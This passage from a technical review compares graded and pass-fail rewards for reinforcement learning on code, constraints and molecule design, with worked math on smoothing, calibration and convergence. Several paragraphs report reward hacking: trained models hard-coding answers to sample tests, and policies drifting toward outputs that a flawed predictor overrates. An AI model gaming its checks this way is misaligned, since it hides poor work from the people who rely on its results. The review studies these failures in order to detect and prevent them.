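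The linear reward is similar to the pass rate, but it beat pass-or-fail by at least four points, whereas Li and colleagues saw no gain from the pass rate. One difference is that the linear reward stops counting at the first failure, so a program can't make up for an early mistake by passing many later tests. Some misrankings would remain, because a slow program that fails only on large inputs at the end of the list still gets 0.84 for passing the first 84% of tests, or 0.71 after squaring. The pass-or-fail model also barely improved during training, so part of the gap may come from a weak baseline. We can't tell from final scores whether that model would have caught up with more steps, as pass-or-fail did in the longer runs of Li and colleagues.

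*Beyond Binary* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to reconcile the two results. An 8-billion-parameter model with up to four attempts at each problem scored 29.4% on Codeforces problems when trained on the plain pass rate, and 31.6% when trained on the all-or-nothing reward. The pass-rate reward also led to lower scores on two of the other four benchmarks. The paper attributes this to easy tests outnumbering hard ones. In 53% of the problems in the training source, the untrained model already passed more than 90% of the tests at least four times out of five. A program can therefore gain more reward by passing a few extra easy tests than by passing the one hard test that separates it from a correct solution.

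Their remedy divides each test's weight by the number of tests with a similar pass rate, then gives more weight to tests that the model currently fails. If 90 tests are equally easy and one is hard, the 90 together count for less than the hard one. Training with this reward produced a score of 37.6% on Codeforces and beat training with the all-or-nothing reward on all five benchmarks. Adding a separate reward for a full pass raised the Codeforces score to 40.4%.

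Weighting by difficulty without correcting for the number of similar tests scored 35.2% on Codeforces but did worse than the all-or-nothing reward on three of the five benchmarks. That version is the closest to the reweighting that Li and colleagues tried without success. When Wang and colleagues divided by the standard deviation, the corrected method did slightly worse on every benchmark. Its gains were largest with several attempts per problem. With one attempt, it beat the all-or-nothing reward by an average of only 1.3 points.

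The same imbalance is more extreme in software repair. *CodeLift* (2026) points out that most tests for a patch check that existing features still work, so a patch can earn most of the reward without making the requested change.

Partial credit has a clear advantage when the tests contain errors. *X-Coder* (2026), which used the fraction of tests passed as its reward, found that 5.27% of its tests had the wrong expected answer. If such errors are independent, a set of 20 tests has a 66% chance of containing at least one. Every correct program would then fail under an all-or-nothing reward but still score about 0.95 under a pass-rate reward.

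These results support the all-or-nothing reward over the plain pass rate when the tests are reliable and the model sometimes passes them all. The comparison by Li and colleagues covers the most models and algorithms, and Wang and colleagues found similar results for the plain pass rate. The two graded rewards with the largest gains both gave more weight to the last or hardest tests, but each was tested mainly by the team that designed it. Results on instruction following are also mixed, so a result from one task may not hold on another.

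### Signs that a graded reward is misleading the model

A trainer can check a graded reward before and during a run. The table lists what to measure and what failure looks like.

| What to measure | Sign of failure |
|---|---|
| Reward for an empty or constant output | It scores as well as a typical honest attempt |
| Ranking of failed outputs | Outputs with a wrong approach often outscore fixable ones |
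| Advantages in groups with no full pass | Large advantages go to trivial differences, such as whether a program runs |
| Probability of a known full solution after one update | It doesn't rise, although it does when the group includes a full pass |
| Partial reward and full-pass rate, logged separately | The partial reward rises while the full-pass rate stands still |
| Success on hidden tests | The training reward rises but hidden-test success does not |
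| pass@1 and pass@16 | pass@1 holds steady while pass@16 falls |
| A parallel run with the all-or-nothing reward | The graded reward's early lead disappears |

Checking how trivial outputs score requires no training. In the running example, an empty answer is within the length limit and contains no forbidden content, so it earns 0.5 in partial credit, the same as the starting policy's average. If the format check also accepts a blank template, that template scores 0.75, which is higher than the scores of 69% of the policy's real answers.

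To check how well partial credit ranks failed outputs, a trainer can collect some from the starting policy and have a person or a judge model mark which are fixable. The judge shouldn't see the scores, since they can influence its verdict. If wrong approaches score higher than fixable outputs about a third of the time, as they did for Li and colleagues, the trainer should expect weak updates from groups with no full pass. The gradient probe is a more direct test but needs a known full solution for each prompt.

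Early in training, the full-pass rate can look flat even when the policy is improving. If the policy's pass rate on each of four independent constraints rises from 10% to 20%, the partial reward doubles, but the full-pass rate only rises from 0.01% to 0.16%, which is too small a change to detect in a few hundred rollouts. The share of outputs that meet at least three constraints is more informative at this stage because it rises from 0.4% to 2.7%. If each constraint's pass rate instead rises from 50% to 60%, the full-pass rate should roughly double, from 6.25% to 13%. If it stays near 6%, the policy is probably meeting the constraints on different outputs instead of together.

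**Hidden tests and reading outputs.** *X-Coder* describes a manual check of 700 programs from a trained model. Sixty of them (8.6%) contained a shortcut, usually hard-coded answers to the sample tests, and 59 of the 60 failed every hidden test. The shortcuts hardly affected the benchmark score, but a reward based on the sample tests would have given them credit. Giving credit for each test passed doesn't prevent such behaviour by itself. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026), it delayed reward hacking slightly, but not by a statistically significant amount, and models ended up hacking about as much as with the all-or-nothing reward.

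A parallel run comparing graded and all-or-nothing rewards has to continue past the point where the graded reward's lead stops growing, and the comparison should be based on both models' full-pass rates on held-out prompts. Confirming a difference of one or two points requires several seeds, since the three all-or-nothing Lua runs differed from each other by about three points.

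## Replacing a threshold with a graded score or a probability

Many constraints set a threshold on a measured property, such as a molecule's binding strength or an answer's length. Unlike a count of passed tests, the measurement shows how far a failed output was from the threshold. A designer can turn that distance into a graded score, or into a probability that the output meets the threshold.

### Four ways to score one property

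Suppose an output needs at least 0.60 on some property, and write m for its measured or predicted value. Four common scores are:

- A **step** gives 1 if m is at least 0.60 and 0 otherwise.
- A **capped ramp** gives m/0.60, up to a maximum of 1.
- A **sigmoid** is the S-shaped curve 1 / (1 + exp(−(m − 0.60)/s)), where s sets the width. The table uses s = 0.05.
- A **normal probability** treats m as a prediction whose error follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The chance that the true value clears the threshold is Φ((m − 0.60)/σ), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. The table uses σ = 0.10.

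| Value m | Step | Capped ramp | Sigmoid | Normal probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.0003 | 0.00003 |
| 0.40 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.018 | 0.023 |
| 0.55 | 0 | 0.92 | 0.27 | 0.31 |
| 0.60 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.65 | 1 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| 0.80 | 1 | 1 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

The ramp rewards progress equally at any distance below the threshold. Moving from 0.20 to 0.25 adds 0.08 to the reward, and so does moving from 0.55 to 0.60. Under the normal probability, the first move adds 0.0002 and the second adds 0.19, so near misses get a useful signal while distant failures get almost none. The normal probability also keeps rising above the threshold, because a wider margin makes a true pass more likely.

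The sigmoid has nearly the same shape, but the designer chooses its width, whereas σ should match the predictor's actual error. For properties with a preferred range instead of a single threshold, Medina and Janet use a double sigmoid, which falls off on both sides. One of these gives higher scores to molecular weights between 400 and 650.

The width σ determines how much credit a near miss gets. An output at 0.55 scores 0.40 when σ is 0.20 but only 0.006 when σ is 0.02. A more accurate predictor has a smaller σ, so the reward becomes closer to a step function and near misses get almost no credit.

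Greater uncertainty lowers the score of outputs above the threshold but raises the score of those below it. If σ grows from 0.10 to 0.30, the score of an output at 0.80 drops from 0.98 to 0.75, while the score of one at 0.40 rises from 0.02 to 0.25. A policy whose outputs mostly fall below the threshold can therefore gain reward by producing outputs that are hard to predict.

Under GRPO, rollouts that are far from passing can still provide a training signal, because a rollout that scores slightly above seven equal ones gets an advantage of 2.65, however small its lead. Many implementations add a small constant to the standard deviation, which limits this effect. If one rollout is at 0.25 and the other seven are at 0.20, a constant of 0.0001 reduces the advantage to about 1.1.

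### When a probability leaves the goal unchanged

Consider a check whose verdict is random, so that the same output passes on some runs and fails on others. Let V be the verdict, 0 or 1, and let q(y) be the chance that output y passes. Averaging over the verdicts for each output gives

E[V ∇ log π(y | x)] = E[q(y) ∇ log π(y | x)].

Replacing a pass-fail verdict with the probability of passing leaves the expected gradient unchanged, so training still maximises the full-pass rate, but with a less noisy gradient estimate. If an output passes with probability q, its verdict has variance q(1 − q), which is about 0.21 when q = 0.31. Averaging k independent verdicts divides this variance by k, and using the exact probability removes it.

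The equation requires the correct probability for each output. Calibration, in its usual sense, is a weaker condition. It requires only that, for example, 30% of the outputs with an estimate of 30% pass. In the running example, a predictor that assigned 1/16 to every output would be calibrated, since 1 in 16 outputs passes. But all the rewards would be equal, so the policy would learn nothing. A useful predictor also has to give higher estimates to the outputs that are more likely to pass.

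Dividing by the group's standard deviation breaks the exact equality. Suppose one output in a group of eight has a predicted value of 0.55 and the other seven have 0.40, with σ = 0.10. If the trainer uses the probabilities as rewards, the best output has an advantage of 2.65. If it instead draws an independent pass-fail verdict from each probability, that advantage averages 0.73, partly because all eight outputs often fail. Both rewards favour the same output, but using the probabilities gives this group much more weight in the overall update.

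Predicted properties raise a further difficulty because the uncertainty lies in the predictor, while the molecule itself either binds strongly enough or doesn't. In this case, the equation holds on average over the true values consistent with the prediction. But during training, the predictor makes the same mistake every time it scores the same molecule, so sampling that molecule again doesn't average the mistake away.

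### When the property is known exactly

If the trainer can measure the property exactly, using a smooth score changes the goal. Suppose an output must score at least 0.60 on each of two properties, and the reward is the product of two normal probabilities with σ = 0.10.

| Output | First property | Second property | Passes both | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.60 | Yes | 0.50 × 0.50 = 0.25 |
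| B | 0.80 | 0.59 | No | 0.98 × 0.46 = 0.45 |

Output B fails but scores higher than output A. If the four values were predictions with independent errors of 0.10, this ranking would be right, because B would have a 45% chance of passing both thresholds and A would have a 25% chance. If the values are exact, the reward favours an output that the user can't use. The effect grows with the number of constraints, since an output that just clears four thresholds scores only 0.06.

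B still outscores A, by 0.971 to 0.955, if both curves are centred on 0.40 instead of 0.60. A capped ramp corrects the order, giving A a score of 1 and B a score of 0.98. A product of capped ramps always gives 1 to a full pass and less than 1 to a failure. Like other forms of partial credit, it can still favour the wrong policy. A policy that always produces B averages 0.98, while one that passes 90% of the time and scores 0 otherwise averages 0.90.

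### Probabilities as rewards for molecules

Chen and colleagues used their product of probabilities for drug-likeness, ease of synthesis and binding to EGFR, a protein involved in cancer, to train diffusion models. These models build a three-dimensional molecule by gradually removing noise from random atoms. The predictions came from nine surrogate models, one for each property on each of three datasets.

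The reward for a molecule is

R = U × bonus − λ × similarity,

where U is that product. The bonus is larger for molecules that are chemically valid, distinct from the others generated and absent from the training data. The last term penalises a molecule for resembling the rest of its batch, and λ shrinks as training proceeds. The cutoffs also move, following a running average of the properties of earlier molecules.

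The printed formula for a single probability contains an error. For properties where lower is better, it multiplies the probability of exceeding the cutoff by −1 instead of subtracting it from 1. Lower is better for two of the three properties, so the minus signs cancel in the product, and the formula as printed rewards molecules that are hard to synthesise and bind weakly. The trained models moved in the intended direction on both properties, which suggests that the mistake is in the paper, not the code.

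Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the surrogates' errors are independent for a given molecule. Chen and colleagues support this by reporting that the properties are only weakly correlated across each dataset, with no correlation above 0.22 in absolute value. But the prediction errors could still be correlated, for instance if all three surrogates do badly on unusual molecules. Suppose a molecule is predicted to lie exactly on all three cutoffs, so that it has a 50% chance of passing each one. The product is 12.5%, but if each pair of errors has a correlation of 0.5, the true chance of passing all three is 25%.

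The table shows results for the models before and after reinforcement learning. "Usable" molecules are valid, distinct and new. The last column is the share of all molecules that met the targets divided by the share that were usable, which separates improvements in properties from improvements in validity.

| Dataset | Usable molecules | Met all three targets, of all molecules | Met all three targets, of usable molecules |
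|---|---|---|---|
| QM9 | 86.2% → 88.9% | 25.2% → 28.3% | 29% → 32% |
| ZINC15 | 30.1% → 98.8% | 8.0% → 33.4% | 27% → 34% |
| PubChem | 7.2% → 16.2% | 2.2% → 3.0% | 31% → 18% |

The fourfold gain on ZINC15 comes mainly from validity. The share of molecules that were usable rose by a factor of 3.3, and the share of usable molecules that met the targets rose by a factor of about 1.3. On PubChem, usable molecules met the targets less often after training, although few molecules were usable and the margins of error are wide. The targets were also lenient. A molecule could meet them even if it bound weakly and was difficult to synthesize by the paper's own scale.

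The gains were clearer on two other sets of three properties, both tested on QM9. The share of all molecules that met the targets rose from 32.1% to 39.8% on one set and from 29.4% to 36.7% on the other. Among usable molecules, the share rose from 37% to 44% and from 35% to 41%. Training worked on the first set even though its properties were not independent. They were two electron energy levels and the gap between them, so any two determine the third.

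On QM9, Chen and colleagues also tested which parts of the method mattered by removing parts of it or replacing the product of probabilities with another way of combining the objectives.

| Version | Met all three targets, of all molecules | Met all three targets, of usable molecules |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 25.2% | 29% |
| Full method | 28.3% | 32% |
| Fixed cutoffs | 24.9% | 27% |
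| No bonus | 25.9% | 30% |
| No diversity penalty | 25.4% | 39% |
| Weighted sum of objectives | 27.0% | 31% |
| Max-min, which favours the worst objective | 26.5% | 37% |

With fixed cutoffs, the model trained on the product of probabilities did no better than the untrained model. The moving cutoffs seem to have been essential, probably because they keep the probabilities in the range where small improvements change the reward. But they also mean that a molecule earns reward for beating the policy's recent average rather than for meeting the user's targets.

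The full method beats the weighted sum by 1.3 points, and their 95% confidence intervals, each based on three runs, barely overlap. Among usable molecules, the max-min version and the version without a diversity penalty met the targets more often than the full method. But a smaller share of their molecules was usable (71% and 66%), so their overall yield was lower.

None of these versions replaces the probabilities with a pass-fail reward while keeping the rest of the method the same. Three of the rival algorithms used an all-or-nothing reward and scored between 25.2% and 25.8% on QM9, about the same as no training, but they also lacked the bonus, the diversity penalty and the moving cutoffs.

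Chen and colleagues also used much stricter cutoffs, set at the best 10% of molecules on each property. If generated molecules resembled the dataset and the properties were independent, only 1 in 1,000 would pass all three, and 88% of batches of 128 would contain no pass. When they gave the same three algorithms a weighted sum instead of a pass-fail reward, the algorithms' scores rose by 0.7 to 1.2 points, which is within the margins of error. This is the closest the paper comes to a direct test of graded against pass-fail rewards.

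A related method has been tested more widely outside reinforcement learning. Asia Research News' *Smarter Molecule Discovery with AI* (2025), a press release about work at National Taiwan University, reports that ranking molecules by their probability of meeting the thresholds consistently did best across 16 design tasks. That work used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly selects and alters the best candidates. The result supports using this probability to rank molecules, but the work didn't test whether a policy learns well with the probability as its reward.

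### When averaging over the error makes little difference

Medina and Janet also tested during training whether averaging a score over the possible true values works better than scoring the prediction alone. With a sigmoid applied to predicted activity, the two methods gave similar results throughout.

Averaging had little effect because the sigmoid was wide. Activity was on a logarithmic scale, and the score rose slowly, from 0.50 at an activity of 6 to 0.80 at 8. If the prediction is 8 with a standard error of 1, averaging lowers the score only from 0.80 to 0.78. Averaging matters much more near a sharp threshold, so a designer who already uses a gentle sigmoid can expect little benefit from it.

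Averaging also does not correct a predictor that consistently errs in one direction. Suppose an output's expected value is 0.55 but the predictor estimates 0.65. With a threshold of 0.60 and σ = 0.10, the output scores 0.69 instead of 0.31.

### When outputs drift to where the predictor is wrong

Training favors outputs with high scores, and some scores are high only because the predictor is wrong. Suppose 1,000 outputs all have a true value of 0.40 and the predictor's errors have a standard deviation of 0.10. About 23 of the predictions will exceed the threshold of 0.60. The highest will be around 0.72, so that output will get a pass probability of 0.89 even though its true value is below the threshold.

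Medina and Janet measured this drift. They trained one activity predictor on 800 molecules and used it as part of the reward, then checked the results with a second predictor trained on about 36,000. As training went on, the first predictor's scores rose but the second's did not. The first overestimated activity by about 0.9 units on average, roughly an eightfold error in potency.

One remedy, adding the predictor's confidence to the score as another objective, barely changed the numbers of true and false hits. The other, giving uncertain molecules less weight in the update, raised the share of hits that the second predictor confirmed from about 0.50 to 0.75 and nearly doubled the number of confirmed hits. The second predictor is also a model, so these are not laboratory confirmations.

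The successful remedy may not work in GRPO without changes. In Medina and Janet's algorithm, each molecule has a target log-probability, and the weight controls how strongly training moves the policy towards it. In a policy gradient with a fixed baseline b, multiplying an output's advantage by a weight w is the same as replacing the reward R with w(R − b), so the weights would change the goal as well as the size of the updates.

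In a simulation with random errors that grew with distance from the training data, the policy moved towards reliable regions even without a remedy. Random errors don't favour any one molecule for long, so the policy can't learn to exploit them. But with the real predictor, the policy moved into uncertain regions. A simulation of noisy rewards can therefore make a design look safer than it is.

Physical simulations have exploitable errors too. *In Search of Beautiful Molecules* gives the example of docking scores, which estimate how well a molecule fits a protein. A generator can raise the score by adding long, flexible chains that touch more of the protein, but these chains also make the molecule harder to synthesise and less able to cross membranes.

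Chen and colleagues checked their surrogates' calibration by comparing the stated confidence of prediction intervals with how often those intervals contained the true value. The average gap was between 2 and 10 percentage points on held-out molecules from the original datasets. But *A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery* warns that calibration can get much worse on unfamiliar molecules, which generative design is meant to produce.

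Overconfidence is especially harmful when the reward multiplies several probabilities. Suppose three properties each have a predicted value of 0.80 and a threshold of 0.60. If the predictor's stated error is 0.10 but the real error is 0.20, the product is 0.93 when it should be 0.60. Overconfidence also makes the scores for near misses too low. An output with a predicted value of 0.40 for one property scores 0.02 on that property when it should score 0.16.

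Chen and colleagues did not use the surrogates to evaluate their final results. They recalculated drug-likeness and ease of synthesis with standard software and binding with a docking program, which guards against mistaking surrogate errors for progress. The trainer could also have computed drug-likeness and ease of synthesis exactly during training, so the surrogate's uncertainty about them was avoidable. For these two properties, the probability served mainly to soften thresholds that the trainer could have checked directly.

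Yoshizawa, Ishida and colleagues (2025), in *A data-driven generative strategy to avoid reward hacking in multi-objective molecular design*, give a molecule no reward unless it is similar enough to the training data of every property predictor. Similarity runs from 0 to 1, according to how many structural features two molecules share. Their system repeats the design process with different similarity limits to find ones that are strict but still allow good molecules. For one set of cancer-drug targets, it chose limits of 0.66 for activity, 0.55 for metabolic stability and 0.43 for membrane permeability.

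Without these limits, the predicted properties improved, but the molecules moved far from the training data and stopped resembling known drugs. With the limits, the designs kept a structure typical of drugs against the same protein and included an approved drug. The system searches with a fixed generator and doesn't train a policy on the reward, so a strict limit may do less harm here than in reinforcement learning.

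A reliability limit is also a threshold, so it can give near misses no credit. In *Integrating Pharmacokinetics and Quantitative Systems Pharmacology Approaches in Generative Drug Design*, molecules were scored pass-fail on whether they lay within the predictors' reliable range. More than 40% of the generated molecules passed, but in some scenarios that share didn't rise during training. The paper suggests that pass-fail scoring may be the cause and proposes scoring the distance from the reliable range instead, but doesn't test this.

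### Using a judge model's probability

If the trainer samples "yes" or "no" from a language-model judge, switching to the judge's probability of "yes" removes the sampling noise but doesn't correct the judge's errors. If the judge gives a wrong answer a 0.7 probability of "yes", the average reward for that answer is 0.7 either way.

If the trainer instead uses the judge's more likely verdict, the score jumps from 0 to 1 when the judge's probability of a pass crosses 0.5. Replacing the verdict with that probability changes the goal of training, just as replacing a threshold with a graded score does for an exactly measured property. Responses with probabilities of 0.49 and 0.51, which the verdict scores as 0 and 1, then get almost the same score.

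When a judge writes out its reasoning before answering, the probability of "yes" depends on that reasoning, and another attempt could lead to a different conclusion. Using this probability as the score removes only the randomness in the final word. To reduce the randomness from the reasoning, the trainer has to average over several attempts, which takes several times as much compute.

There is only weak evidence that these probabilities carry useful information when the judge is a small model. In tests by Xie and colleagues, a classifier trained on a small model's activations predicted GPT-4o's labels far better than the model's own yes/no probability did. The tests did not measure the results of training a policy on that probability, but they suggest that a designer with labelled examples should consider training a classifier before relying on the judge's own probability.

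Poor calibration matters more when the reward combines several requirements. Suppose a judge gives one answer probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5 on two requirements, and another answer 0.7 on both. The products are 0.45 and 0.49, so the second answer scores higher. If answers rated 0.7 actually pass 60% of the time and the other ratings are accurate, the second product should be 0.36, and the first answer should score higher. The combined reward therefore ranks the two answers incorrectly, even though the judge ranks them correctly on each requirement.

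A trainer can check the judge's calibration by grouping human-labelled outputs by the judge's probability and comparing each group's average probability with its actual pass rate. About 100 labelled outputs per group are enough to estimate a pass rate to within 10 percentage points. The trainer needs to repeat the check on outputs from later in training, because a policy that has learned to raise the judge's score may produce answers whose pass rates no longer match the judge's probabilities.

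## How a smoother reward changes exploration and convergence

Replacing a threshold with a graded score changes the reward for each output. It also changes how much the expected reward rises when the policy improves slightly, and therefore how fast training can progress. This effect has an exact formula when there is one measured property and one threshold.

### One threshold in closed form

Suppose each output has a value x, drawn from a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation s, which we call the policy's spread. An output passes if x is above T, so the pass rate is Φ((m − T)/s), with Φ defined as before.

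With the mean measured in units of the spread s, the pass rate has a slope of 0.40 when the mean is at the threshold, so raising the mean by 0.1s raises the pass rate by about four percentage points. When the mean is 4s below the threshold, about one output in 32,000 passes and the slope is only 0.00013.

Now replace the pass-fail reward with the normal probability Φ((x − T)/e). This is the chance that x plus a normal error with standard deviation e exceeds T. The sum of x and the error is also normal, with variance s² + e², so the expected reward is

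Φ((m − T) / √(s² + e²)).

A policy with the wider spread √(s² + e²) would have exactly this pass rate under the original threshold. With e = 2s, the combined spread is 2.24s. At 4s below the threshold, the slope is 0.036, about 270 times larger than with spread s.

In *Effectiveness of Curriculum Learning Depends on Reward Sparsity and Competing Optima*, Vastola, Huang and colleagues (2026) model an agent learning to hit a small target. The reward is a bell-shaped bump around the target, and its variance again adds to the variance of the agent's exploration. They therefore treat changing the width of the reward as equivalent to changing how widely the agent explores.

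### Differences between smoothing and exploring

The two methods give the same expected reward, but exploring needs more rollouts. The table shows how many rollouts each method needs for the estimated gradient to be as large as its standard error. The mean is four times the original spread below the threshold, and the baseline is fixed at the average reward.

| Reward | Policy's spread | Slope | Rollouts needed |
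|---|---|---|---|
| Pass-fail | s | 0.00013 | about 32,000 |
| Pass-fail | 2.24s | 0.036 | about 25 |
| Normal probability, e = 2s | s | 0.036 | about 5 |

The wide policy still fails on 96% of its outputs, which all earn 0, and 74% of its groups of eight contain no pass. The normal probability gives every output a different score, so every rollout carries some information.

This advantage depends on the score taking little compute. Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, tested a compute-intensive graded signal on maths problems. They cut each solution at five points, sampled four continuations from each cut, and used the share that reached the right answer to credit each step. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model, this beat a reward for the final answer alone by 1.5 points after the same number of updates. But the continuations used 91% of all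 generated tokens. With equal tokens, the model trained with step-level credit made 50 updates instead of 584 and scored 14.3 points lower. With equal training time, it scored 7.8 points lower.

Smoothing the reward for an exactly measured property also changes the goal of training, even with a single threshold. With e = 2s, a policy that always lands 0.2s above the threshold scores 0.54, while one that lands 4s above it half the time and s below it otherwise scores 0.64, even though it fails half the time. Exploring more widely avoids this error because each output still earns the correct reward, but it makes the outputs more variable. In a language model, raising the sampling temperature varies every property of the output at once, so an attempt to explore different lengths can damage correctness and format.

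The expected rewards differ in how far they keep rising once the mean passes the threshold. The next table gives the slope of each as the mean rises. The ramps increase by 1 for each improvement of one spread, and the capped ramp stops increasing at T.

| Position of the mean | Pass-fail | Normal probability, e = 2s | Capped ramp | Uncapped ramp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 spreads below | 0.00013 | 0.036 | 1.00 | 1 |
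| 2 spreads below | 0.054 | 0.12 | 0.98 | 1 |
| At the threshold | 0.40 | 0.18 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 2 spreads above | 0.054 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 1 |
| 4 spreads above | 0.00013 | 0.036 | 0.00003 | 1 |

The capped ramp's slope equals the share of outputs still below the threshold, so it shrinks as the policy succeeds. An uncapped ramp's slope doesn't shrink, so if the property is brevity, it keeps rewarding shorter answers long after they all fit the limit. A wide normal probability levels off, but late. Its slope at the threshold is also less than half the pass-fail slope, so a width that helps a weak policy learn slows learning once the policy is good.

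When the mean is a distance d below the threshold, the slope is largest if the smoothing width e makes the combined spread √(s² + e²) equal to d. If d = 4s, the best width is about 3.9s. Once the mean is within one spread s of the threshold, any smoothing reduces the slope. Vastola and colleagues likewise recommend shrinking the target as the agent improves, because a target that stays too wide makes the gradient shallow.

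### How long convergence takes

A small slope greatly lengthens training. Suppose the mean moves at a speed proportional to the slope, with exact gradients and a fixed spread s. Reaching the threshold from four spreads below then takes about 47 times as long with the pass-fail reward as with the smoothed reward at e = 2s. Starting six spreads below instead of four multiplies the pass-fail time by about 14,000 but the smoothed time by only 5.

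Vastola and colleagues derive the same pattern for their agent. When the reward falls with squared distance from the target, it is informative everywhere, and the time to converge grows with the logarithm of the starting distance. When the reward is a narrow bump, the time instead grows exponentially with the square of the starting distance, measured in effective target widths.

Learning can partly correct this. In one model, the agent responds to varying inputs, and its errors spread its actions out. When the target is far away, training first increases these errors until the spread of actions matches the distance to the target. If the inputs vary enough, the convergence time then grows only with the cube of the distance. The normal model has a similar effect. When the policy's mean is four standard deviations below the threshold, the slope of the expected pass-fail reward with respect to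 the standard deviation s is four times its slope with respect to the mean. Smoothing with e = 2s lowers that ratio to 0.8, so it also weakens the incentive to explore.

Penalizing effort creates a different problem. If the penalty grows as actions move further from zero, a narrow target can leave two local optima, one near the target and one where the agent stops trying, which Vastola and colleagues call "quitting". In their simplest case, the quitting optimum cannot exist if the effective target width is more than about 38% of the target's distance from zero. The remaining optimum may fall short of the target, so the width still has to shrink later. If it shrinks too soon, the agent gets stuck at the quitting optimum. These results describe average updates for a one-dimensional action, so they help explain the mechanism but can't predict training times for a language model.

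*Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (Fu, Frans and colleagues, 2026) calculates the ratio of the gradient to its noise for tasks with many parts. If a model completes each of n parts with probability p, given that it has completed that part's prerequisites, the ratio scales as p^(n/2) with an all-or-nothing reward. With credit for the fraction completed, it scales as 1/√n under some further conditions. At p = 50%, going from four parts to eight divides the ratio by 4 with the all-or-nothing reward and by 1.4 with partial credit. Keeping the same precision therefore takes 16 times as many rollouts with the all-or-nothing reward and twice as many with partial credit.

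*On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) proves a related result for a simplified transformer. Beyond a critical task length, the gradient from a reward for the final answer shrinks exponentially with the number of steps. Both results concern tasks of a single difficulty, but real datasets usually include some easier prompts that can get learning started.

### Reward variance and flat objectives

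A more general argument links learning speed to the variance of the reward. Since subtracting the mean reward leaves the policy gradient unchanged, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

‖∇E[R]‖ ≤ √Var(R) × √E‖∇ log π‖².

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) uses this bound to argue for learned costs that vary more between outputs. In the normal model at four spreads below the threshold, the pass-fail reward has a bound of 0.0056 and an actual slope of 0.00013. The smoothed reward, which is the normal probability with e = 2s, has a bound of 0.042 and an actual slope of 0.036. Its bound is higher, and its slope comes much closer to that bound.

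*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that low reward variance slows training as well as weakening the first update. The time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as the variance to the power −1/3. A pass-fail reward has variance p(1 − p), where p is the probability of passing, so going from the running example's four constraints to eight multiplies this lower bound by about 2.5, though the actual time may grow much more.

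They also prove that a reward can rank every pair of outputs correctly and still train a policy arbitrarily slowly if it gives nearly equal scores to the outputs the policy usually produces. To test this, they trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model with several reward models, using a stronger reward model as the ground truth. One reward kept the ground truth's ranking but compressed the differences between scores, reducing its variance to 0.11. It improved the policy much more slowly than a reward with a variance of 0.63 that ranked only 66% of the policy's output pairs correctly. After one pass through the data, improvement in the ground-truth reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with ranking accuracy on the policy's own outputs.

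Some of the inaccurate rewards even outperformed the ground-truth reward in the first couple of passes. With longer training, their gains levelled off sooner or reversed, much as the pass rate's early lead faded in code training. The same reward can have high variance for one policy and low variance for another, which is another reason to adjust the width as a policy improves.

Razin and colleagues used RLOO for these experiments. GRPO would undo a uniform compression of the rewards because it divides by their standard deviation. In the normal model with very large groups, this division reduces the benefit of smoothing from a factor of 270 to about 36. With groups of eight, though, the pass-fail reward would almost always give no update.

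Reward variance alone is not enough for learning, because the bound is only an upper limit. *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning* included random rewards as a control for its relabelling method, and they did little to improve the robot policy.

A graded reward can also slow a policy's learning even when the reward's variance is informative. Shang and colleagues prove this for a simple policy that chooses among one excellent output, one mediocre output and many bad ones. If the excellent output starts out rare enough compared with the mediocre one, rewarding the mediocre output can delay success arbitrarily long, even with exact gradients. This happens because the policy first puts nearly all its probability on the mediocre output, where the gradient is almost zero.

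The theorem assumes that the outputs share no features. If the mediocre and excellent outputs have similar features, learning the first doesn't necessarily hinder learning the second, but if their features conflict, the policy may never reach the excellent output. The normal model is a favourable case, since raising the mean towards the threshold always makes passing more likely. In contrast, gradually improving a brute-force program that passes most of its tests may not lead to a correct one.

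### Why potential-based shaping rarely protects a graded reward

Designers have long known that extra rewards can lead a policy astray. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, describes a simulated bicycle rider that learned to ride in circles because this kept earning the reward meant to guide it. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a kind of extra reward that avoids the problem. Give each state a number Φ(state), called its potential, which is unrelated to the normal function above. For a move from state a to state b, add

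F = γΦ(b) − Φ(a),

where γ is the factor by which the task discounts later rewards. This leaves the optimal policy unchanged. Ng and colleagues also prove that any other added reward may change it, unless the designer knows more about the task.

The proof adds up the discounted shaping terms of an episode. Each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only the first and last potentials remain. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that the potential must be zero in every final state. The total is then −Φ(start) whatever the policy does, so the ranking of all policies stays the same and a rider gains nothing overall by circling back.

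Language-model training often treats a whole output as one step from the prompt to a final state. The only bonus that fits the potential-based shaping theorem is then −Φ(prompt), which is the same for every output and disappears when GRPO subtracts the group mean. The theorem does not cover a bonus that depends on the output, such as 0.75 for meeting three constraints, so that bonus may change which policy is optimal.

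If each token counts as a step, the theorem allows rewards along the way. In the running example with γ = 1, an answer could earn 0.25 as it meets each constraint, but the final step would have to subtract the whole sum. *Progressive Point Matching* omits this deduction for failed attempts, as Fu and colleagues point out, so failed attempts keep partial credit. Their reward has the same optimal policies as the all-or-nothing reward, provided that some policy always succeeds and success earns full marks. But it can rank imperfect policies differently, which potential-based shaping never does.

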